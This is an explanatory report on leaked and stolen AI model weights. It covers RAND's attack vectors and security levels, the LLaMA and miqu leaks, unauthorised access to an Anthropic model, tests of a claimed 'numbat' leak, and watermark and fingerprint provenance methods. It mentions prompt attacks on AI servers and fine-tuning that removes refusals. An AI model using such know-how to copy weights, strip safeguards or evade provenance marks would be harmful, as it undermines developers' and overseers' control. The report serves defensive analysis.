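# Leaked and secretly stolen AI model weights: what an outsider can detect

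## What model weights are and how a copy can leave a developer

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many multiplications and additions, and predicts what text should come next. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the predictions are good. RAND, a US research organisation, wrote in its 2024 newsletter *One Way to Make AI More Secure* that the weights represent "everything a model has learned". The weights are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone with those files and suitable computers can run the model.

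Copies of model weights have already leaked. The weights of Meta's LLaMA appeared online in 2023, and those of a Mistral model called miqu appeared in 2024. A state that stole weights would have good reason to keep them secret, so outsiders such as regulators, auditors, journalists and rival companies would have to judge from indirect evidence whether a theft had happened.

### Why a copy is enough

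Training a leading model takes a great deal of money, data and skill, and the weights are the result. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost. According to RAND, the thief then needs only computing power to run the model and its architecture, the layout into which the weights fit. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Many employees know the architecture, an engineer can memorize it, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

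To run at normal speed, a model needs its weights in the memory of the chips that run it, so a terabyte of weights takes at least thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes each. A state or a large company can get that many, but doing so is still hard for an amateur.

The developer also loses control over how people use a copy. Some of that control comes from filters that screen requests and answers, logs that staff can review, and the power to close an account. These all depend on the developer's own servers, so they don't come with a copy. The rest comes from safety training, which teaches a model to refuse some requests, such as one for help with a weapon. The effects of this training are in the weights, so a copy keeps them, but its new holder can train the model further on examples in which it complies, until it stops refusing. This further training, called fine-tuning, needs far less computing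 than the original training did. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, lists fine-tuning among the things a thief can do with a weight file without doing any research. Models whose developers publish the weights on purpose have the same weakness, which CBS News covers in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026).

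### How large the files are

The size of a weight file follows from two numbers: how many weights, or parameters, the model has, and how many bits of storage each one takes up. Eight bits make a byte, so:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 65 billion parameters, the size of the largest LLaMA of 2023, takes up 130 billion bytes, or 130 gigabytes (GB), if each parameter is stored in 16 bits. A model with a trillion parameters stored in 8 bits each takes up one terabyte (TB), or 1,000 GB. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

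| Parameters | Bits per parameter | File size | Time to send at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 billion | 16 | 130 GB | 17 minutes |
| 65 billion | 4 | 32.5 GB | 4 minutes |
| 1 trillion | 16 | 2 TB | 4.4 hours |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1 TB | 2.2 hours |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | 1.1 hours |

The rows with fewer bits show the effect of quantisation, which means storing each weight less precisely. This shrinks the file but reduces the model's quality somewhat. A thief who can process the weights before sending them may accept the lower quality.

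RAND assumed in 2024 that leading models, already terabytes in size, would keep growing, and that their size would make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Weights are easier to protect in this way than a research idea or a password, but a terabyte fits on a portable drive and can take as little as two hours to copy. Size helps protect the weights only if the developer measures or limits outgoing data.

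### A theft that removes nothing

Copying a model's weights leaves the original files unchanged. The developer can keep serving customers with the model, and an inventory would show no files missing. The developer can discover the theft only through traces of the copying, such as a record of who read the files or an unexplained flow of data, or because the copy turns up in someone else's hands. If there are no traces and the copy stays hidden, the developer may have no reason to investigate.

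Developers keep several legitimate copies of the weights for research, testing and customer service, which makes the search for a stolen copy harder. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as one way for an attacker to get in, and recommends keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems. An owner cannot usefully recover stolen weights, because a thief who hands over a drive or deletes a file in front of witnesses may have another copy elsewhere.

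### Leak, theft, access and imitation

A weight compromise is any event in which someone obtains a copy of a model's weights without authorisation, whether or not anybody notices. It is a public leak if that person posts the copy where anyone can find it, and a covert theft if they keep both the copy and the fact that they have it secret. A covert theft can become a public leak years later if the taker, or someone who steals the copy from them, publishes it.

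Unauthorised use of a model differs from a leak or theft because the user never holds the weights. The clearest recent case is that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding security flaws. *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (Bloomberg, 2026), citing one unnamed person and documents, reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release, which Tech Brew (2026) gives as 7 April. According to Fortune's retelling, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member worked for a contractor of Anthropic. The group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training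 company. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

None of these accounts describes anyone copying the weights, although Fortune's headline used the word "leaked". The group sent requests to a model running on computers it did not control. Anthropic could end that access by closing the route, but no developer can cut off access to a copy of the weights once it is out. Quiroz-Gutierrez also quoted David Lindner, a security executive at the firm Contrast Security, who said that if a random Discord forum could get in, "it's already been breached by China". The case gives some reason to doubt how well Anthropic and its partners guarded the route to the model. It is weak evidence about the servers that hold the weights, and Lindner cited no sign that China had a copy. The case became public because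 members of the group talked to a reporter, which a state intelligence service would be unlikely to do.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model imitates the old one without containing a copy of its weights. RAND includes distillation among the attacks it studied because the study covered the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights. The difference between distilling a model and copying its weights matters to an outside observer because a distiller can work entirely through the service the developer sells, without entering the developer's network.

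### The ways in

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 attack vectors (methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights) and sorted them into nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a software flaw unknown to the vendor (a "zero-day") |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
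| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A deliberate backdoor in a security product |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | A prompt that makes a server run the attacker's code |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reading data from the signals that equipment gives off |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
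| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Going through a vendor that has access to information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee, or getting an agent hired |

RAND found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems. For a few, it relied on experts who said cases existed but were not public. Some tools are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND stressed that strong defences against one category of attack do not make up for weak defences against another. For example, an excellent network defence does little to stop a researcher with legitimate access who takes a bribe.

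### Attackers and defences on a five-step scale

RAND also graded attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defences by security level, from SL1 to SL5. Each security level should stop most attackers at the matching capacity level. The figures below are upper limits for a single operation.

| Step | Operational capacity (attacker) | Security level (defence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs: one person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Can likely stop amateur attempts |
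| 2 | Professional opportunists: one capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Can likely stop most opportunistic efforts by professionals |
| 3 | Crime syndicates: ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; also insiders | Can likely stop crime syndicates or insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state services: 100 people, a year, $10 million | Can likely stop most such operations |
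| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states: 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, the highest security level, than for the levels below it, writing "could plausibly be claimed" instead of "can likely". In 2024 it considered SL5 not yet achievable and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. SL4 is already demanding, because RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably infeasible for attackers up to OC3 but feasible for those at OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals may never have considered them.

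RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they agreed less about the upper half of the scale than the table suggests. On the top two levels, some thought SL3 measures would protect against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, and the rest fell in between.

In December 2026, news reports applied the scale to OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same position, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places them below SL3. The difference matters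 because a company below SL3 may fail to stop a criminal group or a disgruntled employee. In either case, a state service running a standard operation would have a fair chance of success. Such a rating measures how exposed the weights are and is not evidence that anyone has stolen them.

The 2026 RAND study extends both scales from weights to research secrets, the techniques and know-how behind better models, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. They list 44 attack vectors for these secrets. A research secret can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, with no large file to notice. Stolen weights work at once, but a stolen technique helps only a thief who has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Such a thief can keep using the technique in one model after another. Those models would have their own weights, so a search for copied weights would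 not reveal the theft.

### Who is in a position to notice

Outside observers include the general public, journalists, rival companies, and most regulators and auditors. They see what people publish or sell: files on download sites, models that answer questions over the internet, company statements and court papers. They cannot see the developer's internal systems and logs, so they can learn a lot about a public leak but almost nothing about a covert theft.

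The developer can check its logs to see who read the weight files and how much data left its network, provided that it recorded these things and the intruder did not tamper with the records. It cannot see the thief's computers, where the copy would be.

A government with intelligence services may learn of a theft before the victim does, because it can intercept communications, recruit people inside a foreign laboratory or break into the network where a stolen copy runs. Some of this knowledge reaches the public. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI said in September 2026 that China-based companies were distilling US models. Developers also gain expertise by recruiting from US intelligence agencies, as Constantin (2026) described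 in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, with OpenAI reportedly hiring from the CIA.

Many of the national security experts whom RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Estimates of how often such attacks happen will therefore be too low if they are based on published cases, and only people with access to the secret cases can say by how much.

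## Public leaks: how they came to light and how to check a claimed one

A public leak is the easiest weight compromise to learn about, because the person who posts the files usually wants others to find them. Outsiders still have to work out whether the files are what the poster says they are. For LLaMA and miqu, the developer's reaction more or less settled that within days. An upload called "numbat", supposedly a copy of an unreleased Anthropic model, appeared in November 2026. It seems to have drawn no such reaction, so judging it depends on checks outsiders can make themselves.

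### LLaMA, 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta began offering LLaMA, four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, to selected researchers. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, people at research institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations could apply if they agreed to a noncommercial licence. Meta decided each application separately and gave successful applicants the weights, so copies were soon on computers that Meta did not control.

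On Friday 3 March someone posted a torrent link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Torrent users pass parts of a file to one another, so the owner has no central server to shut down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described how quickly the link spread. Someone also filed a pull request (a proposed edit) in Meta's public code repository on GitHub, asking Meta to add the torrent link. A commenter on Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* noticed that the request had stood for days and wondered whether the leak was a publicity stunt. That is unlikely, because Meta filed takedown requests when users put copies on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

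Meta neither confirmed nor denied the leak in public. A spokesperson told reporters that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the company stood by its way of releasing models. The takedown requests came close to a confirmation, since a company has little reason to demand the removal of files that are not its own. Any approved researcher could run a better test than relying on Meta's statements, by comparing hashes of the official files with hashes of the files in the torrent. A hash is a short code computed from a file's entire contents, and if two files' hashes match, the files are identical.

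The number of official copies made it harder to tell who had used the leak. The Verge asked Shawn Presser (shawwn on GitHub), a researcher who had been posting examples of LLaMA's output, to confirm that he had downloaded the models from 4chan. He replied that he had got them from Facebook. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer who turned the 13-billion-parameter model into a chatbot, also said his download was legitimate. None of these accounts identifies who first posted the torrent.

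### Miqu, 2024

On or about 28 January 2024, a user named "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and an anonymous 4chan user posted a link to it the same day. Unlike LLaMA, it came without a developer's name, so users had to work out its origin.

One clue was the prompt format, the layout in which a user's text has to reach the model. VentureBeat reported that the format given in the upload's description was the same as the one used by Mistral, a French AI company. Another clue was how well the model did on tests. On EQ-Bench, which tests how well models understand emotions, it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model. In early community tests covered by The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best openly published model, on most measures, and beat the company's stronger Mistral Medium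 on some. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, asked whether the model's name stood for "MIstral QUantized".

None of these clues was strong alone. Anyone can copy a prompt format, and a high score doesn't identify who made a model. But few organisations could have trained a model that good, and most of those had no reason to use Mistral's format, so the clues together made Mistral a reasonable guess. They could not show how the model had got out. Some users suspected that Mistral had released it on purpose, because the company had published Mixtral through an unexplained torrent not long before.

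Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, replied on 31 January that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had made that model by retraining Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, to start work quickly with a few customers. A comparison of weights alone could have traced miqu to Llama 2 without showing which of the many companies building on Llama 2 had produced it.

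Mensch did not say how Mistral knew who was responsible. Neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder reports that Mistral traced the customer through the watermark, a trait put into a model so that its owner can recognise copies. The watermark could have identified the customer only if Mistral had given each customer a different one, and Mensch did not say that it had. Mistral might also have checked its records of who had received that version, or the employee might have admitted it.

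Mensch commented on the upload, suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but Mistral did not ask for the files to be removed. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion attached to the upload, one user called for its removal out of respect for Mistral, and others replied that they would upload it again or share it by torrent. By then a user called 152334H had produced an unquantised version. The conversion could not restore the detail that quantisation had removed, but it changed the files, so an investigator looking only for exact copies of the original upload would have missed this version.

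### What the two leaks have in common

In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so nobody needed to break into Meta or Mistral. The people who leaked the weights seem to have wanted others to use them. The LLaMA leak came with a request that Meta advertise the torrent, and Mensch blamed the Mistral leak on enthusiasm. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta's attempt at a middle course had left LLaMA "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out" while still relatively closed to the general public.

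These features explain why the leaks came to light so fast. Because of them, the LLaMA and miqu leaks also give some evidence of how often trusted recipients pass weights on, but very little of how often intruders steal weights and keep quiet.

### Break-ins, and leaks of other things

The best-known public leak that may have begun with a break-in involved NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and images. In October 2022 it announced a breach of its code repositories, and files for its image models spread online by torrent. The weights came from inside the company, but as in the other two cases, the leak became public because people shared the files openly.

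No developer appears to have confirmed a public leak of closed weights in 2025 or 2026. Several similar-sounding incidents in 2026 involved other material. In March, Anthropic accidentally included internal source code in a release of Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic attributed the leak to a packaging mistake. Fortune (2026) reported that it contained around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files and did not expose Claude's weights. In September, someone offered to sell code that supposedly came from a new breach at Mistral. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, reported the company's denial and noted that the code looked a lot like material leaked in May.

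Leaked code can still help someone fake a leak of weights. Source code can contain codenames, comments and hints about unreleased products, which a forger can use to make an upload look as if it came from inside the company. The numbat upload relies on one of these details.

### The numbat upload

In November 2026 an anonymous Hugging Face user, burner22, uploaded what they described as a checkpoint, a copy of a model saved partway through training, from Anthropic's next large model. On the upload's page, *numbat*, burner22 gave the model's size as about 14 trillion parameters in 114 layers. The weights fill 772 files, or shards, totaling 7,720,300,817,720 bytes (about 7.72 TB). The answer to "Is this real?" was "Yes," but when asked on the same page how they got the checkpoint, burner22 replied that they could say no more than what was already there.

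burner22 gave four reasons to believe the claim. One is the name. A comment in the leaked Claude Code source reads "Remove this section when we launch numbat", according to burner22, so numbat was a real codename. The other reasons are that the design is what one would expect of Anthropic's next model, that the numbers in every shard are consistent with the storage format, and that the file sizes and the index agree with each other.

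A person with no access to Anthropic could have met all four conditions. The codename had been public since March. Anyone can describe a plausible design, and the two main techniques that burner22 named for numbat's layers, Gated DeltaNet and Multi-head Latent Attention, come from published research. Consistent numbers are no harder to fake, because a forger can generate random numbers and convert them with standard quantisation software, which enforces the rules of the format.

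According to burner22, Anthropic's evaluation team converts each checkpoint to NVFP4, a 4-bit format, so that it can run on Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Nvidia designed NVFP4 for its own chips, and Hugging Face's tags for the upload include the name of an Nvidia quantisation tool. Software can unpack the format on other hardware, so the story is possible, but NVFP4 would be a strange choice for a team that works on Amazon's chips.

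### File structure and size

The easiest check is whether all the files are present and their total size fits the claim. burner22's table of files names only the first shard, and the rest are described elsewhere on the page as "all uploading", so a checker would begin by counting the shards. They should average about 10 GB each, which is consistent with burner22's statement that each is under 10.6 GB.

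NVFP4 stores each weight in 4 bits. It also stores an 8-bit scale, a number by which the software multiplies the weights when it unpacks them, for every block of 16 weights. That adds half a bit per weight, so:

14 trillion × 4.5 bits ÷ 8 = 7.875 TB

The actual total of 7.72 TB would hold about 13.7 trillion weights at that rate, which is close enough to "about 14 trillion".

Hugging Face, however, shows the model's size as 6.8 trillion parameters, less than half of what burner22 stated, and critics of the upload pointed to the gap. Most of the gap comes from how the website counts. The shards are in safetensors, a format in which each file opens with a header listing the type and dimensions of every tensor (a block of numbers) in it. According to the description of *vacuum-16t*, a joke model uploaded by a user called tsfrm, Hugging Face multiplies each tensor's dimensions and adds up the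 results without reading the numbers. Numbat's tensors are all listed as 8-bit, 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, so the 4-bit weights must be stored in pairs inside 8-bit numbers, and the website counts each pair once.

tsfrm's joke model happens to provide a comparison. Its headers do use a 4-bit type, and there Hugging Face counts 16.5 trillion parameters in 8.25 TB, exactly two per byte. If numbat's headers used the same type, the count would be roughly double. Twice 6.8 trillion is 13.6 trillion.

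Doubling is only a rough correction, because some of the numbers in the files are scales and others are weights that burner22 left at higher precision. The file size allows a closer test. At one byte each, the 6.8 trillion counted numbers would take up 6.8 TB, which leaves 0.92 TB to explain. The table shows two possibilities, treating all the higher-precision numbers as 16-bit.

| | If the count leaves out the scales | If the count includes the scales |
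|---|---|---|
| Pairs of 4-bit weights | 6.80 TB | 5.23 TB |
| Scales | 0.85 TB | 0.65 TB |
| 16-bit weights | 0.07 TB | 1.84 TB |
| Total size | 7.72 TB | 7.72 TB |
| Total weights | about 13.6 trillion | about 11.4 trillion |

The left-hand column fits burner22's figure well. The right-hand column fits tsfrm's account of the counting method better, but it would put the model more than 2 trillion parameters short of the claim. Anyone can check which is right by downloading the headers, which are tiny compared with the shards, and adding up the tensors by name. Either way, packing two weights into each byte explains most of the gap, and the 6.8 trillion figure does not show that numbat is fake.

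Passing these tests is weak evidence that a claimed leak is real. Safetensors requires each file's length to match its header exactly, with no gaps or overlaps between tensors, but a file can satisfy those rules and contain only zeros. *leviathan-19t*, for example, consists of 19 trillion zeros and has a stated size of 9.5 TB. Hugging Face's storage system recognises repeated blocks of data and transfers each one only once, so tsfrm had to send less than a megabyte to create a model of 8.25 TB. In *Spam*, Anuragog311 complained that another upload was wasting thousands of gigabytes, and its maker replied that the files only appeared to total nearly 10 TB and took up 28 MB on the servers. *NullNet Mini* was made by copying one shard of zeros 9,999 times and is about 73 times as large as tsfrm's model by parameter count.

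A checker can rule out this kind of fake by comparing the hashes of the shards and reading a sample of the data. If numbat's data do not repeat, then burner22 had to send all 7.72 TB, which takes about 17 hours at one gigabit per second. Most hoaxers would not go to that trouble, but someone with no secret data could still do it by sending random numbers, which do not repeat either.

### Trained or random numbers

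Training leaves patterns in weights that random numbers lack, and a checker can look for them in a single shard. For numbat that means downloading about 10 GB, which an ordinary laptop can handle.

The simplest measure is the total norm, which is the overall size of the weights taken together. In *How to reinitialize from scratch GPT2 XL in Hugging Face (HF)?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user compared OpenAI's GPT-2 XL with a fresh copy that had random starting weights. The total norm was about 24,543 for the trained model and 1,637 for the random one. This fifteenfold difference is easy to see, but a forger who knows about the test can pass it by multiplying the random weights by fifteen.

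A test of structure is harder to fool. The weights of each layer form matrices, and each matrix stretches some inputs more than others. For a matrix of independent random numbers with m rows, n columns and standard deviation σ, mathematicians can predict the greatest stretch:

greatest stretch ≈ σ × (√m + √n)

With 4,096 rows, 4,096 columns and a standard deviation of 0.02, the predicted stretch is 0.02 × 128, or 2.56. A trained matrix usually goes well past its predicted value in at least a few directions, because training makes many rows and columns respond to the same patterns. A forger can't imitate this by multiplying random numbers by a constant, because that raises the actual and predicted stretch by the same factor. Many designs also include small sets of scaling factors that start at exactly 1. If they are all still exactly 1, nobody has trained the model.

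The most conclusive proof of forgery would be a published script that anyone could run to regenerate the files exactly. Computers generate "random" numbers by a fixed procedure from a starting value called a seed, so someone who found the forger's seed and procedure could write such a script. Failure to find a seed proves nothing. A contributor to *Load Pytorch weights and see what seed it was trained on*, a thread on the forum for the software library PyTorch, explained that nobody can work out the seed from the weights, and that even someone who knows it needs the same setup, because different hardware may generate different numbers.

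If the weights look like those of a trained model, the checker has ruled out the simplest forgeries. A more careful forger could start from a model whose weights are already public, rename its parts and add to it. Detecting that takes statistical provenance tests, which compare one model's weights with another's.

### Running the model

A model that produces good text is much harder to fake than a set of files. Within days of LLaMA's leak, users showed that it worked. One ran the largest version on a single Nvidia A100 chip, and the programmer Simon Willison got the 13-billion-parameter version working on a MacBook. Miqu's test scores were also evidence that its files contained a working model.

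A checker does not have to judge the text by eye. The standard measure is loss, which depends on the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln(p), averaged over many tokens

An untrained model assigns almost equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, so its loss is close to the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size. *Train It & Run for Real*, a tutorial from the chip maker Tenstorrent, teaches beginners to check for this value before training. Numbat's vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, so an untrained version would score about 11.8. A large trained model usually scores around 2 on ordinary English. burner22 wrote that the checkpoint came from step 1,830,000 of about 1,960,000, or 93 per cent of the way through the main stage of training. If that is true, its loss should be clearly closer to 2 than to 11.8.

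Numbat's size makes this test expensive, because holding 7.72 TB in memory takes at least 97 chips with 80 GB each. A tester willing to wait could use far less memory by loading one layer at a time from disk, computing its result and moving on to the next. That would be much too slow for a chatbot, but measuring the loss on a few paragraphs takes only a few passes through the model.

Running the model is also a security risk. burner22 supplied the program that runs it, and one of the suggested ways of loading it uses a setting that lets the uploader's code run on the tester's computer. The safetensors files hold only data, but the program could do anything, including installing malware, so a tester should read the code first and run it on an isolated machine. burner22 says the weights load without errors, but this is weak evidence that they are genuine, because burner22 also supplied the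 program they have to fit.

### Comparing outputs with the official service

If the developer sells access to the model, a checker can give the same prompts to the official service and to the model in the suspect files. With randomness set as low as possible, two copies of the same model should give nearly the same answers. Quantisation causes small differences, and the developer may have updated the service since the leak, so a partial mismatch doesn't prove the files are fake.

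According to burner22, Numbat is an unreleased model that has not had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Even if that is true, its answers would not resemble those of any Claude model that Anthropic sells, so comparing them cannot test the claim.

A checker could still compare the models indirectly. Anthropic's service reports how many tokens a given text contains, so a checker could see whether numbat's tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens, gives the same counts. A match over many unusual texts would be hard to explain as chance. A mismatch would be weaker evidence, because developers sometimes change tokenisers between generations. A checker could also ask numbat to complete sentences about events of 2026. If the completions reflected none of those events, numbat might be an older public model under a new name.

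### What the developer says

A developer can settle whether a claimed leak is real faster than any test, but some responses are stronger evidence than others. Mensch's confirmation was strong evidence because Mistral had little to gain from inventing a leak and he gave details about the model's history. Meta's takedown requests were nearly as strong. A denial is weaker because the company has an interest in making it. Outsiders can sometimes check a denial against other evidence, as Amir did by noting how closely the code on sale in September resembled the code from May. Silence is the weakest evidence, because a developer might ignore a hoax to avoid drawing attention to it, or keep quiet about a real leak while its lawyers and investigators work.

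Anthropic does not appear to have commented on numbat. The closest it has come is an essay that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November 2026, which is quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the main stage of its training, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents or a credible concern" about one. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) adds that Anthropic might extend the delay in January.

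The passage counts somewhat against numbat. If pretraining of the next model had not begun by the end of November, nobody could have copied a checkpoint from 93 per cent of the way through it. burner22's claim could then be true only if numbat came from another unreleased model that Anthropic had already been training. Amodei was explaining a delay when he made his remark about incidents, so it covers less than it may seem to. He did not write that no one had taken any weights, and he did not mention the upload.

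As of early December 2026, it appears to be unsettled whether numbat is authentic. It is more likely a hoax, because nothing burner22 offered as evidence required access to Anthropic, the account of the chips is odd, and people were already uploading enormous empty models to the same website for fun. Anyone with a laptop can get a firmer, though not conclusive, answer by testing whether the numbers in one shard look like trained weights.

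## How to test a suspect model for copied weights

Checks for trained weights do not catch a forger who renames a public model and uploads it as a leak. Investigators face a similar problem when a company fine-tunes a rival's model and sells it as its own. In both cases, they have a suspect model and some idea of its source. They need a provenance test, which measures how likely it is that one model derives from the other.

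### Why likeness is not enough

Two models can resemble each other without sharing any weights, because developers train them on much the same text. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) compared models' answers to 40 randomly chosen exam questions with four options each. Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave the same answer as its own instruction-following version on 32 questions, and the same answer as Qwen3-1.7B, which Alibaba trained separately, on 21. Pure guessing would produce about 10 matches, so agreement well above chance is not enough to show copying.

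A provenance test checks whether the suspect is more similar to the source than independently trained models are. The tester picks a measure of similarity, uses it to compare the source with each of a set of unrelated models, and sets a threshold that few or none of them reach. A suspect that reaches the threshold tests positive. The detection rate is the share of true copies that test positive, and the false-positive rate is the share of unrelated models that do. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate.

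A positive result is evidence that two models share weights, but it does not show who copied whom or whether the copier had permission. For example, thousands of models built legally on Llama 2 should test positive against it.

Testers can look for a mark that the developer planted, or compare the suspect model's weights or answers with the original's. A planted mark is called a watermark, and a trait the model already has is called a fingerprint, although many researchers use "fingerprint" for both.

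### Planted marks: secret questions

The simplest watermark is a set of secret questions paired with unusual answers. The developer fine-tunes the model on these pairs before releasing it. Anyone who knows the pairs can later ask a suspect model the questions and count how many of the planted answers it gives.

Suppose an innocent model gives the planted answer once in 1,000 tries, and the tester asks ten different questions. There are 120 ways to choose three questions out of ten, so the chance of exactly three hits is:

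120 × 0.001³ × 0.999⁷ ≈ 0.00000012

The chance of four or more hits adds almost nothing to this, so three or more happen by chance about once in eight million trials. A copy could lose seven of its ten planted answers and still stand out. This calculation assumes that the rate of one in 1,000 is right and that a hit on one question doesn't make a hit on another more likely. If innocent models gave the planted answer once in ten tries, three or more hits would happen about 7 per cent of the time.

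Choosing the planted answers is harder than counting them, because random words are distinctive but a model that learns many absurd answers to sensible questions gets worse at everything else. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) looked for answers that are sensible but uncommon. They had a language model write 16-token questions in ordinary English. For each question, they ranked the source model's possible next tokens by probability, excluded the most likely ones, which together held 80 per cent of the probability, and picked the answer at random from the next three. During fine-tuning, they mixed in ordinary text and kept pulling the weights back towards their original values, so that the model's other behaviour changed little.

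With this method they planted 24,576 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, without significantly lowering its benchmark scores. They then fine-tuned marked copies on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and answers. In copies with 1,024 pairs, 77 per cent of the pairs survived, and in copies with 8,192, more than 60 per cent did.

The random choice among three tokens also limits false positives. As long as it stays secret, an innocent model can expect to match no more than a third of the answers, whatever its habits are. If the tester asks M questions and raises an alarm at more than m matches, then:

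false-positive rate ≤ exp(−2 × (m − M/3)² ÷ M)

With 100 questions and an alarm set to go off above 60 matches, the chance of a false alarm is at most about one in 1.5 million. A copy that has kept 77 per cent of its pairs would almost certainly set off the alarm.

Thousands of pairs are useful because whoever runs the suspect model sees the questions in each test, which can make those pairs unusable for later tests. A developer can also use the pairs to mark each recipient's copy differently, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the person who leaked it.

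### Planted marks: a faint pattern in many answers

In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) spread the mark over everything the model writes on one subject or in one language. Their main experiments used French. At each position in the text, a secret key and the tokens just before it determine which tokens in the vocabulary are "green" and which are "red". They trained the model to favour green tokens slightly when it replies to French prompts and to write normally otherwise. A reader would not notice the difference, but someone with the key can count the green tokens.

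To test a suspect, they ask 1,000 questions in French and collect up to 200 tokens of each reply. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, text from an unmarked model should be about γ green. The distance from that, in standard deviations, is:

z = (green share − γ) ÷ √(γ × (1 − γ) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of tokens, and the full formula also includes a correction to the variance. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and 51 per cent of the tokens in a marked model's text are green. In one reply of 200 tokens, z is about 0.3, which could easily happen by chance. Over 200,000 tokens, z is about 8.9, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion billion trials. A sample that large can still reveal the pattern after fine-tuning has weakened it a great deal.

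Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked three models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, then applied 25 changes that people commonly make when adapting or deploying a model. These included fine-tuning, quantisation, new standing instructions and pruning (removing the less important weights). They tested each modified model five times and found the watermark every time.

They never found it in 15 trials on the unmarked originals, but a test with a false-positive rate of 18 per cent would still raise no false alarms in that many trials about one time in twenty. The formula is a better reason to expect few false positives, because it lets the tester choose the rate in advance.

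### How well planted marks survive

The published results on fine-tuning conflict. Gloaguen and colleagues tested two older kinds of mark under the same changes: the question-and-answer pairs of Nasery and colleagues, and Instructional Fingerprinting, which uses eight meaningless strings as questions. They fine-tuned each of the three models in six ways, and each of the older marks passed all five test runs in only one of the 18 cases.

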